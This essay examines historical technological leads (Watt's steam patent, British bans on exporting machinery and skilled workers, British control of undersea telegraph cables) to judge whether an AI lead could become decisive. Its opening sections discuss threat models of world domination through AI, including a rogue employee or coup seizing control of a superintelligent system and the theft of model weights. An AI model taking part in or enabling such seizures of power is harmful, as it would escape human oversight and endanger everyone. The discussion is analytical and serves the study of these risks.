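# How long technological monopolies have lasted, and what that implies for a lead in AI

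## What a technological lead is and why its length matters for AI

A firm or country has a technological lead while it can do something with a technology that its rivals cannot yet do, or cannot do as well. Britain had one in steam-driven machinery in the early nineteenth century, and the United States had one in atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) expect that the first developer of very capable AI could use it to take lasting power over everyone else, while others expect rivals to catch up first.

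Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call the first view the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, AI systems that can do AI research speed up the development of their successors, so a small head start grows. The leader uses its better AI to develop new weapons, missile defenses and cyberattacks, then disarms its rivals, or threatens to, and stops their AI programs for good. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* spread this view in Washington, thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive." Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. Such expectations matter even if they are wrong, because governments may act on them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout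 Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, see them as the motive for an all-out race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can do.

The opposing view starts from economic history. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organization RAND, describes early advantages as eroding because rivals invest, imitate and shift resources, with only the speed uncertain. Sytsma's shorter essay of the same title says that commanding technological leads "have always eroded," but asks whether AGI could be the exception. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes what it calls the durable lead assumption. It argues that advocates of racing, who point to the huge cost of data centers and to export controls on chips, take for granted that a temporary gain in speed becomes a permanent lead. RAND's *Running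 the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* likewise describes a marathon to spread AI through the economy, where others see a sprint to a finish line.

The most important number is how long a lead lasts, which the claim that leads have "always eroded" leaves out. If a lead takes thirty years to erode, its holder has thirty years to act.

### General-purpose technologies and the choice of past cases

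Anyone who argues from history has to choose a reference class, which is the set of past cases used to estimate how likely something is or how long it will last. For AI the most common choice is general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity. According to the standard account, which the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave in 1995, most of the economy uses a general-purpose technology, the technology keeps improving for a long time, and it prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Electricity, for example, lit houses and drove machines. Generators and motors improved for decades, and cheap power led engineers to redesign the factory and invent household appliances.

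If AI belongs in this class, the record looks reassuring. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay written before GPT-5, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that electricity made Thomas Edison rich but didn't change the balance of power between countries, and every developed country now has it. He found the same pattern with cars and computers. He made an exception for nuclear weapons, because a country either has them or has only ordinary explosives, whereas a country two years behind in AI has somewhat worse AI. He made another for an AI that crosses some threshold and then improves itself enormously overnight.

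So much of the conclusion depends on which class of technology we put AI in. That choice is harder than Alexander's contrast suggests, because AI is a bundle of capabilities. Most of them look like electricity in that they are useful at many levels of quality. A few might look more like the bomb. For example, the ability to break into nearly any computer network might be worth far more to a country that had it alone than if a second country had it too.

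### Lag, tenure and chokepoints

"Lead" has at least three meanings in these arguments, and they can come apart by decades.

- **Lag** is the time a rival needs to match a capability the leader already has. During the lag, the leader has that capability alone.
- **Tenure** is the time one firm or country stays in first place, however small its lag over the next.
- A **chokepoint** is an input or route that one actor controls and can deny to others, such as the only mine for a mineral that everyone needs.

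Suppose a shipbuilder launches a faster cargo ship every year for thirty years, and its nearest rival matches each new ship within four months. The shipbuilder's tenure is thirty years, and the rival's lag is four months. The shipbuilder hopes to take over the docks in every large harbor so that no competitor can unload, but this would take two years of having the fastest ships to itself. It never gets those two years, because the rival catches up within four months of each launch.

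The time the shipbuilder's plan requires is an example of conversion time, which is how long a leader would need to turn a technological lead into power that outlasts the lead. A lead is dangerous if the lag, or control of a chokepoint, lasts longer than the conversion time. Tenure alone is not enough to tell whether it does. A company can top every ranking for decades without ever having any one capability to itself for long enough to do something irreversible with it. Even one year in first place might be enough, however, if the lag lasted the whole year and conversion took weeks.

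Tenure does have an indirect effect, because profits accumulate. If the shipbuilder uses thirty years of extra profits to buy the docks, it controls a chokepoint. The gap in ship speed then hardly matters, because a rival with equally fast ships has nowhere to dock them.

Lag itself needs careful measurement. In a model of agreements to pause AI development, Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates the calendar lag (how long ago the leader stood where the follower stands now) from the catch-up time (how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped). One might expect the two to be equal, but in the model catch-up takes longer. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up what the leader has already worked out. As the gap closes, there is less left to pick up, and the follower has to rely on its own slower work. If *u* is the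 ratio of borrowed progress to own progress at the moment the leader stops, then

catch-up time = calendar lag × (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*.

If *u* is about 4, meaning that the follower borrows roughly 80 percent of its progress, a lag of six months becomes a catch-up time of twelve months. These inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured them. In Gan's model, catch-up time also grows when the follower can borrow less, so a lag observed while leaders publish and sell freely may understate the lag behind a secretive leader.

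### Decisive strategic advantage

The debate's central term, "decisive strategic advantage," comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An actor has this advantage when it has, in the wording that Sytsma quotes, "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination," even if it chooses not to use them.

The advantage a technology gives also depends on what rivals have. The EA Forum's entry on the term (2020) notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a very advanced AI system might overwhelm rivals who had only the AI of 2025, yet fail against rivals whose systems were slightly behind its own. It therefore matters how far behind rivals are. There is less reason to doubt a short lead if progress becomes so fast that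 a few months make an enormous difference in ability, which is the case Aschenbrenner had in mind. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that self-improving AI could produce large leads.

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the opening essay of a series on the subject, discusses something close to conversion time, which it calls "breakout time." It asks whether a rogue employee could take over the world with a few hours' control of a superintelligent system, or whether the leaders of a military coup could do so with a few days' control. The essay gives several reasons to expect conversion to take longer. New weapons need energy and physical experiments as well as intelligence, armed forces have to fit them into what they already have, and a victim might still fire back with its remaining nuclear missiles. But the essay doesn't require outright conquest. It counts an advantage as decisive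 if the leader is able, and plausibly willing, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. A credible threat might achieve that without a war. No one has observed a conversion time for AI, and it is probably the hardest quantity in the test to estimate.

### How history entered the argument about AI

Bostrom himself made the historical comparison, using a table of past technology races. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group, reports that the leading projects in his examples were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. He compared those gaps with the length of the "takeoff," the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff lasts days, a project a few months ahead finishes takeoff before the next one starts it. If it lasts years, several projects go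 through it at the same time, and the leader's margin over the others may be modest.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano added a dissent to Grace's summary. He wrote that new technologies typically spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime alliance. A small group with a better technology usually sells or leases it, because the technology is more useful when more people deploy it, and the rest of the world then does more research than the group can. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need its productivity to jump about 10,000-fold to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. His argument fits general-purpose technologies especially well, since their value lies in wide use. Grace gave the example that a lone inventor of writing should probably not have kept it secret to seize power, however much it might have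 sped up his thinking.

Anyone who thinks a single AI project could dominate therefore has to explain what makes AI unusual. Bostrom's explanation was an abrupt jump in ability. Christiano came to describe the future as an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster, with no single jump, and the debate shifted to whether gradual progress rules out a decisive advantage. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) used the same comparison to argue that it does not. Both sides then drew on industrial history, and how long nations had kept their industrial leads became evidence about AI.

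### How leads end, and whose lead it is

Leads erode through diffusion, imitation, antitrust action and espionage. Diffusion is the spread of a technology to new users and places by any means, including ordinary sales, published research and employees who change jobs. Imitation is a rival's deliberate copying of a product or process, lawful or not. Antitrust law allows a government to stop a dominant firm from shutting out competitors, for instance by making it license its patents or by breaking it up. Espionage is the theft of secrets, which rivals often use to imitate a product or process.

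Espionage could be unusually quick in AI, because a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) has the finished product. Noema's *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said a state that made stealing his company's weights its top priority "would succeed."

Antitrust action can break up a company that leads its competitors, but it cannot end one country's lead over another, so evidence about how one kind of lead ended does not automatically apply to the other. The two kinds of lead can also differ greatly in length at the same time. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei described a scenario in which several American companies would have the millions of chips he expected very powerful AI to require. If export controls kept China from getting as many, the United States and its allies would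 be alone in having such AI, at least for a time, and he thought they might turn "a temporary lead" into "a durable advantage." This group of countries could then hold a long lead even if no company in it was more than a few weeks ahead of the next.

The conversion time also depends on who holds the lead. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* points out that a company, unlike a state, usually cannot threaten others openly with a new weapon, because a government that learned of the capability could neutralize it. According to Grace's summary of Bostrom, large powers that see an intelligence explosion coming (AI that rapidly improves itself) may also want to monitor the projects involved or take control of them. A company seeking lasting power would therefore need time to evade, win over or defeat its own government. If a country's lead is spread across several competing companies, its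 government starts more slowly than the lag alone suggests, because it must first bring them under its command.

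## Steam engines and Britain's ban on exporting machinery

In the age of steam, Britain led other countries and one British company led the industry, and Parliament passed laws to prolong both leads. It gave James Watt, who went into business with the industrialist Matthew Boulton, exclusive rights to the most efficient engine of the day until 1800. It also criminalized taking many kinds of machinery, or the workers who understood them, out of the country. Courts upheld the company's rights, which expired on schedule, but people evaded the ban from the beginning.

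### Boulton and Watt's engine

Thomas Newcomen built a practical steam engine for pumping water out of mines in 1712. Steam filled a cylinder, cold water cooled the cylinder and condensed the steam, and air pressure pushed the piston into the resulting vacuum. Reheating the cylinder for every stroke burned a lot of coal. This hardly mattered at coal mines, but the copper and tin mines of Cornwall had to ship their coal in from Wales. In 1769 Watt patented a separate condenser, a second vessel where the steam condensed while the cylinder stayed hot.

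Engineers judged an engine by its "duty," the pounds of water it could raise by one foot for each bushel (84 pounds) of coal. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, gives a duty of about 9.5 million for an improved Newcomen engine of 1772, 18 million for Watt's early engines and 26 million for his mature design. The last figure may be too high, since Lean, a Cornish chronicler quoted in the industrial history reference Grace's Guide, found no record of any engine reaching it.

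In 1775 Parliament extended Watt's patent to 1800. Boulton and Watt supplied drawings, supervision and a few critical parts at cost. They made their profit from an annual fee of one-third of the money the customer saved on coal compared with a Newcomen engine. If a Newcomen engine would have burned £900 of coal in a year and Watt's burned £300, the mine saved £600, of which it paid the firm £200 and kept £400. The firm could not charge more than the full saving, because a mine would then have done better with a Newcomen engine.

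The firm put up 49 pumping engines in Cornwall between 1777 and 1801, and more than 500 engines of all kinds by 1800. Mine owners welcomed the terms at first but came to hate them. The fees were highest in winter, when there was most water to pump and the mines were least productive. Boulton and Watt also refused to license their condenser to Cornish engineers who had improvements of their own. The best known of these engineers, Jonathan Hornblower, developed a two-cylinder engine in 1781, but the firm's obstruction kept him from perfecting it. Others built "pirate" engines and challenged the patent, until the courts upheld it in 1799.

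Engineers with rival designs had therefore appeared within a dozen years of the patent, and the firm kept its lead for another two decades mostly because of legal protection. When the patent expired, Cornish orders to Boulton and Watt stopped completely, so years of collecting fees had not secured the firm lasting business from the mines. By then it had turned mainly to engines for factories.

### Shared engine reports in Cornwall

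Cornish engines did not improve as soon as the patent expired. According to Nuvolari, their owners were glad to be free of the fee and neglected the engines for about a decade. Then, in 1811, mine managers started a monthly publication, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which gave the design, operating practice and duty of each engine. At about the same time, Richard Trevithick built a new kind of pumping engine in Cornwall. It used high-pressure steam to push the piston directly, and a condenser to get more work from the same steam. He did not patent it, and other engineers copied it freely.

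Nobody could yet calculate from theory how well an engine would run, so engineers made small changes and watched what happened. The reports let them learn from each other's trials. Nuvolari thinks the way Cornish mining was organized made people willing to share their results. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so they gained when the average engine improved. Mines hired engineers one job at a time, so a good published figure helped an engineer get work. Cornish engineers took out only 14 of the 873 British patents on steam engines between 1750 and 1852. According to William Pole, an engineer writing in 1844, the average duty had risen since 1821 from 28 million to more than 50 million, and that of the best engines from 47 million to more than 100 million, about four times the highest figure for Watt's engines.

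### The dispute over the patent

The economists Boldrin and Levine contend in *Case Against Intellectual Monopoly* that Watt's use of the courts set the industrial revolution back "by a decade or two." In *James Watt* (2008), an extract from the finished book, they only ask whether it did so. *Against Intellectual Monopoly* reports that Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year while Watt's patent lasted, and more than 4,000 a year in the thirty years after it. It also reports that fuel efficiency changed little under the patent, then rose fivefold between 1810 and 1835.

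Steam horsepower in Britain grew by about 5 percent a year both before and after 1800. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) uses estimates of 5,000 horsepower in 1760, 35,000 in 1800 and 160,000 in 1830. The yearly additions were larger after 1800 mainly because there was already more steam power in use. Horsepower per worker grew slightly faster before 1800 (4.3 percent a year) than in the three decades after (3.9 percent).

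The argument is then about whether Watt's patent delayed the high-pressure engine, which became the most important line of development and appeared only around the time the patent ended. The patent mentioned engines that would work "by the force of steam only." *High-Pressure, Part I* (2022), a history of the western steamboat, notes that Watt never built one and discouraged everyone else from doing so. Nuvolari reads the patent as broad enough to block rivals and thinks it did serious harm to innovation. In *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded* (2011), Selgin and Turner blame the delay on other things, including the common belief that high-pressure engines were too dangerous. They suggest that Watt's monopoly may even have hastened the new engine. This is plausible, since an engine that needs no condenser is one way around a patent on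 condensers.

Two reviews of the dispute mostly side with Selgin and Turner. Langlois (2010) is himself skeptical of broad patents, but in *Intellectual Steam* he relays their points that English law at the time did not allow a patent on a general idea and that metalworkers could not yet make safe boilers. *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?* uses new archival material to portray Boulton and Watt as reluctant to sue and ultimately willing to license. That is hard to reconcile with Hornblower's experience, although a firm could refuse one rival and license other users.

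Langlois also cites the historian Nick von Tunzelmann's estimate that British national income in 1800 would have been only 0.1 percent lower without Watt's engine. Boldrin and Levine could answer that steam counted for so little because the patent had kept it scarce, but steam power was no cheaper three decades after the patent expired. By Crafts's figures, a steam horsepower in a typical Lancashire textile mill cost £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830. High-pressure engines did not pay in textile mills until a better boiler arrived in the 1840s. The patent probably did slow down Hornblower and some others in Cornwall, but the case that it delayed the whole industrial revolution is weak.

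### The bans on emigration and exports

Britain also protected its national lead by law. Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, counts ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. In 1719, Parliament first made it a crime to recruit workers for foreign employers, after the financier John Law had taken 200 to 300 people to France, including wives and apprentices. Later Acts covered textile machinery, metalworking tools and equipment for making paper, glass and pottery.

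According to *Artisans Abroad* (Bensimon, 2023), anyone who recruited workers to go abroad risked a £500 fine and a year in prison, and a worker who left Britain could lose his nationality and property. Someone caught exporting a machine forfeited it, paid a £200 fine and went to prison for a year. But the Board of Trade, which administered the rules, often exempted steam engines, and Boulton and Watt exported them regularly even during the wars with France.

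The government was most successful against recruiters inside Britain. The historian J. R. Harris, on whose work Bensimon draws, found that some French agents lived in fear of arrest and that the authorities sometimes seized their recruits or relatives. In 1798–99 prosecutors tried the businessman Lieven Bauwens and his British associates for luring workers to France by telling them they were going to Hamburg. The judge said "all is over" if foreigners took away Britain's manufactures.

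The ports were much harder to police. Officials could not easily tell a skilled mechanic from a laborer, and 100,000 people left Ulster for the United States between 1783 and 1812. Some emigrants lied to get out. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy 1977) quotes a letter from Samuel Mearbeck, a cutler who reached Boston with his tools. When American customs officers asked how he had left England without swearing a false oath, he replied with a line of satirical verse to the effect that an oath belongs to whoever imposes it.

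Smugglers hid machines in packages of other goods and sent them to small ports such as Rye, where fishermen took them across the Channel. Exporters also shipped machines in pieces or under false descriptions, and no one could stop drawings from leaving the country. The threat of punishment worked against its purpose by discouraging emigrants from coming home. Bensimon, summarizing Jeremy's research, says the Board made limited efforts at enforcement until about 1807 and then gave up.

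In 1824 Parliament let skilled workers leave but kept the ban on exporting machines. Joseph Hume, the member of Parliament who had pressed for reform, thought Britain would do better to export the machines and keep the workers. Expert witnesses disagreed about what a foreigner needed to copy a machine. London engineers thought drawings from an encyclopedia would be enough for the French. Manufacturers from Manchester and Glasgow insisted that only a full-size machine, not a model, would allow a perfect copy.

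From 1825 the Board of Trade decided export licenses case by case, much as American officials have done with advanced chips. By 1843 it had received 2,098 applications and refused about 10 percent. Textile manufacturers had fought to keep the best machines away from foreign competitors, while machine builders wanted foreign customers. By the early 1840s many textile manufacturers had also come to support free trade. Foreign workshops were increasingly making the machines themselves, so the ban lost British builders sales and protected few secrets. Parliament repealed the ban in 1843.

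### How rivals caught up, and how long it took

A machine was of limited use without someone who understood it. In 1783 an English spinning mule, one of the most advanced cotton-spinning machines of the time, reached Philadelphia, but the local mechanic Joseph Hague could not assemble it. Rivals therefore tried to recruit skilled workers as much as to obtain machines.

The French state made it a policy to acquire English technology and recruit the workers who knew it. John Holker, a Lancashire man who had fled to France after fighting in a failed rebellion, settled in Rouen in 1751. According to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*, he worked for decades under the head of the French trade department, collecting details of English methods, samples and tools, and enticing workers across the Channel. He brought two of the main English spinning machines into France, and the king ennobled him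 for it. Harris traced about 1,000 British artisans and manufacturers who moved to France between 1710 and 1800.

The United States relied more on private ambition. Samuel Slater left Derbyshire after reading in a newspaper that Pennsylvania had paid a reward for textile machinery, and he became a founder of the American cotton industry in Rhode Island. Francis Cabot Lowell obtained the design of the power loom while in Britain in 1810–11. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, was the decisive figure in Belgium. He had settled in Verviers by 1798 and opened a workshop for wool machinery in Liège in 1807. The territory was then French, so Napoleon's blockade of British goods protected him from British competition. In 1817 the family opened a factory with its own mines, coke ovens and machine shops, and by the late 1830s it employed more than 2,000 people.

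These cases give some idea of how long the lag was, although the dates measure different things.

| Technology | In Britain | Abroad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning jenny | Patent in 1770 | First known jenny in Philadelphia, 1774–75 | 4 to 5 years |
| Lace machine (bobbin net) | Invention in 1809 | A smuggled machine in Lille by 1821 | 12 years at most |
| Arkwright's water frame, for spinning | Patent in 1769 | Simplified version in an American patent petition, 1790 | About 21 years |
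| Iron production | Ahead in 1817 | France behind in 1817 | About 35 years |
| Steam supplies as much power as water | 1830 | United States, 1860s | 30 years or more |

The short gaps at the top measure only the time until the first copy existed abroad. Pennsylvania could not compete with Lancashire just because Philadelphia had one spinning jenny.

The iron figure comes from Bensimon's account of Georges Dufaud, a French ironmaster who toured Britain's largest ironworks, in South Wales, in 1817. French ironmaking as a whole was some thirty-five years behind, but the best French works were much closer. When one of his Welsh hosts visited the works Dufaud managed, he found them comparable to his own and said, "You stole it from us." In 1820 Dufaud began bringing over British workers, eventually about fifty, for a new plant at Fourchambault. He later told a French inquiry that his French workers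 wasted more fuel and iron because they had learned the trade as adults, but that their children would be as good as the English. So he expected the lag in the most skilled jobs to last about a generation. By the mid-1840s his company was the fifth-largest iron producer in France.

The gap in American steam power is the least useful measure of a lag in ability, because American manufacturers could know how to build steam engines and still have little reason to use them. Water power was cheap, and Crafts reports that steam became the cheaper choice in most places only in the 1850s.

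Britain's lead lasted much longer than any of these lags. Industrialization was under way in Belgium by the 1820s, in France after 1830 and in Germany after 1850, yet Britain was still the leading industrial nation in 1870. If its lead began in about 1780, it had lasted ninety years, though the margin was shrinking by then. Britain's share of the combined manufacturing output of Britain, France, Germany and the United States fell from 45 percent in 1825–34 to 35 percent in 1875–84. German coal output rose from an eighth of Britain's in 1820 to a third in 1870.

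### What steam was worth while Britain was ahead

Steam did little for the British economy in the years when Britain was furthest ahead. Crafts estimated its contribution by multiplying the growth of steam horsepower per worker by the share of national income that went to the owners of steam engines, then adding the savings from cheaper steam power. Between 1760 and 1800, horsepower per worker grew by 4.3 percent a year, but engines earned only 0.1 percent of national income, so the extra horsepower added 0.004 percentage points to annual productivity growth. The savings added about as much again.

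Steam's total contribution to growth was 0.01 percentage points a year before 1800 and 0.02 from 1800 to 1830. With railways included, it rose to 0.20 points from 1830 to 1850 and peaked at 0.38 between 1850 and 1870. The published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), puts the peak about a hundred years after Watt's invention. The estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as new ways of organizing factories around steam, but Crafts thinks these too came mostly after 1850. The main textile inventions all first ran on other sources of power.

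Steam spread slowly because early engines were expensive to run and water was a good substitute. Steam did not match water power in Britain until 1830, when engines were about 1.5 percent of the country's capital stock. Even in 1870, when Britain had about 2 million steam horsepower, mining and cotton used almost half of it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has based a theory of national power on this kind of slow spread. Britain came closest to a monopoly on steam when the technology was worth least. By the time steam was transforming the British economy, both bans were gone and British contractors were building railways in France.

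Britain gained a great deal from its wider industrial lead. In 1860 it had 2 percent of the world's people and 40 to 45 percent of its modern industrial capacity, by the figures Bensimon cites, and it used five times as much energy from modern fuels as Prussia. Its empire was growing by about 100,000 square kilometers a year, often at the expense of people who were much further behind in industry than France or Belgium. It is hard to say how much of that expansion Britain owed to machinery, since it also had a strong navy and an empire before it had many steam engines. But the lead did not give Britain the power to hold back its nearest rivals. Belgium, France, Germany and the United States all industrialized, even though Parliament tried for more than a century to stop other countries from acquiring British skills and machines.

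## Britain's control of submarine telegraph cables

Britain kept its lead in undersea telegraph cables more successfully than its machines and mechanics, which Parliament failed to keep at home. Other countries also learned to make and lay cables, but for about half a century they still sent much of their long-distance traffic over British lines. In wartime, British officials could read or stop the messages.

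### British firms, ships and landing sites

A submarine cable had a copper core to carry the signal, insulation made of gutta-percha (a natural latex from Southeast Asian trees), and an armor of iron wire. A British company laid the first lasting one across the English Channel in 1851. An Atlantic cable laid in 1858 failed within weeks, and the first permanent one opened in July 1866. By the early 1870s, according to Not Even Past's *To Rule the Waves*, cables had reached India, Australia, East Asia and South America.

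British firms dominated every stage of the business. In the 1860s John Pender, a Manchester cotton merchant, merged a gutta-percha company with a cable maker to form the Telegraph Construction and Maintenance Company, which made two-thirds of the cable laid in the nineteenth century (Headrick and Griset, *Submarine Telegraph Cables*, 2001). Pender also founded the companies that became Eastern and Associated, which ran the lines to India and beyond. In 1896, 24 of the world's 30 cable ships were British (ZME Science, 2010). The government provided subsidies, and the empire had islands and ports where cables could conveniently come ashore.

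Trained staff were scarce even in Britain. In 1915 the Post Office had to supervise the laying of a cable to Arctic Russia, although its engineers had worked almost entirely on short lines under the Channel. Encyclopedia Britannica's *Submarine Cable Telegraphy* (c. 1921) describes how contractors and Eastern Telegraph Company employees taught the engineers deep-sea work at short notice.

Britain's share of the world's cable, measured by length, fell for decades. Headrick and Griset put it at two-thirds in 1892. *Radio Versus Cable*, by Headrick, gives British firms 56.2 percent in 1908, against 19.5 percent for the United States and 9.4 percent for France. By Encyclopedia Britannica's figures, British companies owned about 44 percent in 1921 (130,000 of 298,000 nautical miles), and ZME Science gives 42.7 percent for 1923. These figures aren't all comparable, since the 1921 one excludes government-owned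 cables. The website History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications has an older count, apparently from about 1890, in which private companies owned nine-tenths of the world's 120,000 nautical miles. It describes those companies as "nearly all British," which suggests a share well above two-thirds. Britain kept building as its share fell, and its companies had more cable in 1921 than the whole world had in about 1890.

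Cable length is only a rough measure of control. On the North Atlantic, the busiest route, the American firm Commercial Cable carried half the traffic by 1887, and in 1911 another American firm, Western Union, leased the last two cables that British companies owned there. But many foreign cables came ashore in Britain or its colonies, where British officials had access to them. Eastern also controlled the Danish company that ran the land line across Russia to China and the American company that ran a cable across the Pacific. *Digital Chokepoints* (Porcellacchia, Trebesch and Wache, 2026), which compiles a database of every known international submarine cable since 1850, estimates that 65 percent of telegraph messages in 1900 went through British-controlled cables.

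In 1902 the governments of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand opened a cable across the Pacific. This completed the "All-Red Line," a telegraph route around the world that touched only British territory, which maps usually showed in red. One stretch, from western Canada to Fanning Island, ran 3,458 nautical miles without a stop. The route still depended on private companies' cables to cross the Atlantic, and these came under American management when Western Union leased them. The British government acquired its first Atlantic cable in 1917, by capturing a German one.

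### Censorship, cable cutting and interception

Britain began to exploit its position openly in 1898, when British and French expeditions met at Fashoda on the upper Nile. The British commander, Kitchener, could telegraph London through Cairo. He refused to let the French use the line, so they had to rely on couriers. Porcellacchia and colleagues write that Kitchener selectively sent bad news about the French position. The French government came to believe that its expedition was in serious trouble, which contributed to its decision to back down.

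A year later, during the Boer War, British censors banned telegrams in cipher or in foreign languages south of Aden, unless London approved them. They wanted to suppress independent war reporting and cut the Boers off from sympathizers in Europe. The ban also hampered French and German officials writing to their own colonies, and both governments protested.

By 1914 the British had planned for a larger cable war. Within four hours of the declaration of war, a British ship in the English Channel cut both of Germany's cables to New York, which had carried 826,000 messages the year before. During the war Britain and its allies captured about 20,000 nautical miles of German cable and used some of it themselves. British engineers diverted one of the New York cables to Halifax in Canada, and the French took the other to Brest.

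Cutting the cables also made German messages easier to read. Germany had to send its telegrams to the Americas by radio or through neutral countries. The neutral routes passed through relay stations under British control, where staff could copy the messages. The copies went to Room 40, the Admiralty's codebreaking unit. In one of them, the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, proposed an alliance with Mexico against the United States. The telegram's publication in early 1917 helped turn American opinion toward entering the war.

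Censorship also affected ordinary business. Companies paid for cablegrams by the word, so they used private codes to fit long messages into a few words. The Allied censors banned these codes. Encyclopedia Britannica gives the example of a firm that spent about £40 a week on coded cablegrams. The same messages would have cost £320 in plain English.

### The limits of cable power

Britain's cable network depended on the Royal Navy for protection. In 1898, during the Spanish-American War, the United States Navy cut several cables off Cuba even though they were British-owned. Early in the First World War, German raiders cut British cables at Fanning Island and in the Cocos Islands. The staff at Cocos had set out a length of spare cable as a decoy, which the Germans also cut, and they sent an alarm that led to the destruction of the German cruiser *Emden*.

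Neither raid did much harm. According to the Museum of the History of Science in Oxford, spare routes and British naval superiority kept the All-Red Line working almost without interruption throughout the war. Encyclopedia Britannica says that if the Allies had lost control of the sea, even for a while, the enemy would soon have cut the British cables in the Mediterranean. The same cables would have been a much less useful chokepoint for a country with a weak navy.

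Even with its navy, Britain could not cut off Germany's communications. The Germans still had radio and neutral routes, and they fought on for more than four years. Decoding the Zimmermann telegram was a great success for British intelligence, but nobody can say how much sooner it brought the United States into the war, or whether the Americans would have stayed out without it. In peacetime the British government could hinder its rivals, for instance by refusing them landing rights for their cables, but it never found a way to stop them from building their own networks. Control of the cables gave Britain an advantage in particular crises over some fifty years, but no lasting power over France, Germany or the United States.

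### Rivals with cables of their own

Foreign firms were in the cable industry almost from the start, with the German firm Siemens & Halske competing for orders in the 1850s. But running a cable at a profit was harder than making one. When a French company opened an Atlantic service, the dominant British company, Anglo-American, cut its rates by 50 percent and later by 84 percent. The French company nearly went bankrupt and had to join Anglo-American's cartel. Elsewhere, British cables had more than enough capacity for the messages that foreign traders and colonial officials wanted to send, so a second cable would have earned little.

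By the end of the nineteenth century, German manufacturers no longer needed British help. Headrick and Griset judge them "fully competitive" by then in cables, cable ships and electrical equipment. In 1904 a manufacturer at Nordenham made and laid a cable from Germany to New York via the Azores, according to Prysmian's *General Cable History*.

The use of cables as weapons in 1898 and 1899 persuaded governments to pay for separate networks. Germany had laid almost no submarine cable until then. In November 1899 its government asked parliament for money to build a network, and a state-backed company opened a direct line from Emden to New York the next year. In France, the ministers of war, the navy and the colonies backed a resolution calling for independent national telegraph links. The United States had just acquired Hawaii, Guam and the Philippines, and President McKinley wanted a Pacific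 cable "wholly under the control of the United States." Porcellacchia and colleagues find that a growing share of this new cable was laid in corridors that Britain had dominated.

They also looked for this pattern over the whole period since 1850. When global military threats rose by one standard deviation (a typical-sized swing), countries on good terms with the leading cable power built about 47 percent more cable, and countries on bad terms with it built about 122 percent more. This is a correlation, and the two groups of countries may differ in other ways. But it fits the history of 1899, when Britain's censorship gave its rivals a reason to pay for cables that made little commercial sense. Governments that restrict exports of chip-making equipment today risk giving their rivals a similar reason to build their own.

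Headrick calls French and German attempts to build independent cable networks "hopeless," because cables were so expensive and British ships could cut them in a war. Germany's experience supports his view. It spent fifteen years building its network and lost its direct link to the United States in a few hours. The Americans did much better, owning 71,000 nautical miles of cable by 1921. They had also begun to use their control over who could land cables on their coast. In 1920 the United States refused to let Western Union land a cable in Florida because it would have connected with a British company's lines to Brazil.

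### Radio as a substitute

Copying the technology had reduced Britain's share to a little under half by the early 1920s. Radio made that share much less important.

Guglielmo Marconi, an Italian whose company was British, opened the first transatlantic radio stations in 1907. They used long waves, which needed enormous antennas and a lot of electricity to cross an ocean. The French station at Sainte-Assise had sixteen towers, each almost as high as the Eiffel Tower, and used as much power as a small town. A pair of transatlantic stations cost up to $4 million, compared with $7 million for a cable, but cables were more reliable, so neither technology had a clear commercial advantage. Radio gained ground after the First World War, mainly because the cables were full and a transmitter took less time to build.

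Radio appealed most to countries that were short of cables. France invested heavily in it to bypass the British network. In the United States, the navy and General Electric pushed Marconi's company out of the market and set up the Radio Corporation of America. The British government was short of money and already had cables to its empire, so it hesitated. By 1923, high-powered long-distance stations totaled 3,400 kilowatts in the United States and 3,150 in France, but only 700 in the whole British Empire, hardly more than in defeated Germany. Headrick concludes that Britain's predominance in world telecommunications had vanished by then. British companies still owned over 40 percent of the world's cable that year, so cable ownership alone would not have revealed the change.

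Short-wave radio nearly put the cable companies out of business. In 1924 Marconi tested short-wave sets between England and stations as far away as Sydney, and they worked for 23.5 hours a day. A short-wave transmitter cost a twentieth as much as a long-wave station with the same reach and used a fiftieth of the electricity. It could send up to 200 words a minute, as fast as the newest cables. The British Post Office charged four pence a word to Australia by short wave, a twelfth of the cable rate. Within six months of opening, its service had taken 65 percent of the cable traffic to India and Australia.

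Eastern and Associated announced that it would close down, sell its cables and pay out its reserves to shareholders. To prevent this, the government arranged a merger of Britain's overseas cable and radio services in 1929. The new company, later called Cable and Wireless, was to use its radio profits to keep the old cables running, including lines that hardly anyone used, at a cost of about $2.5 million a year.

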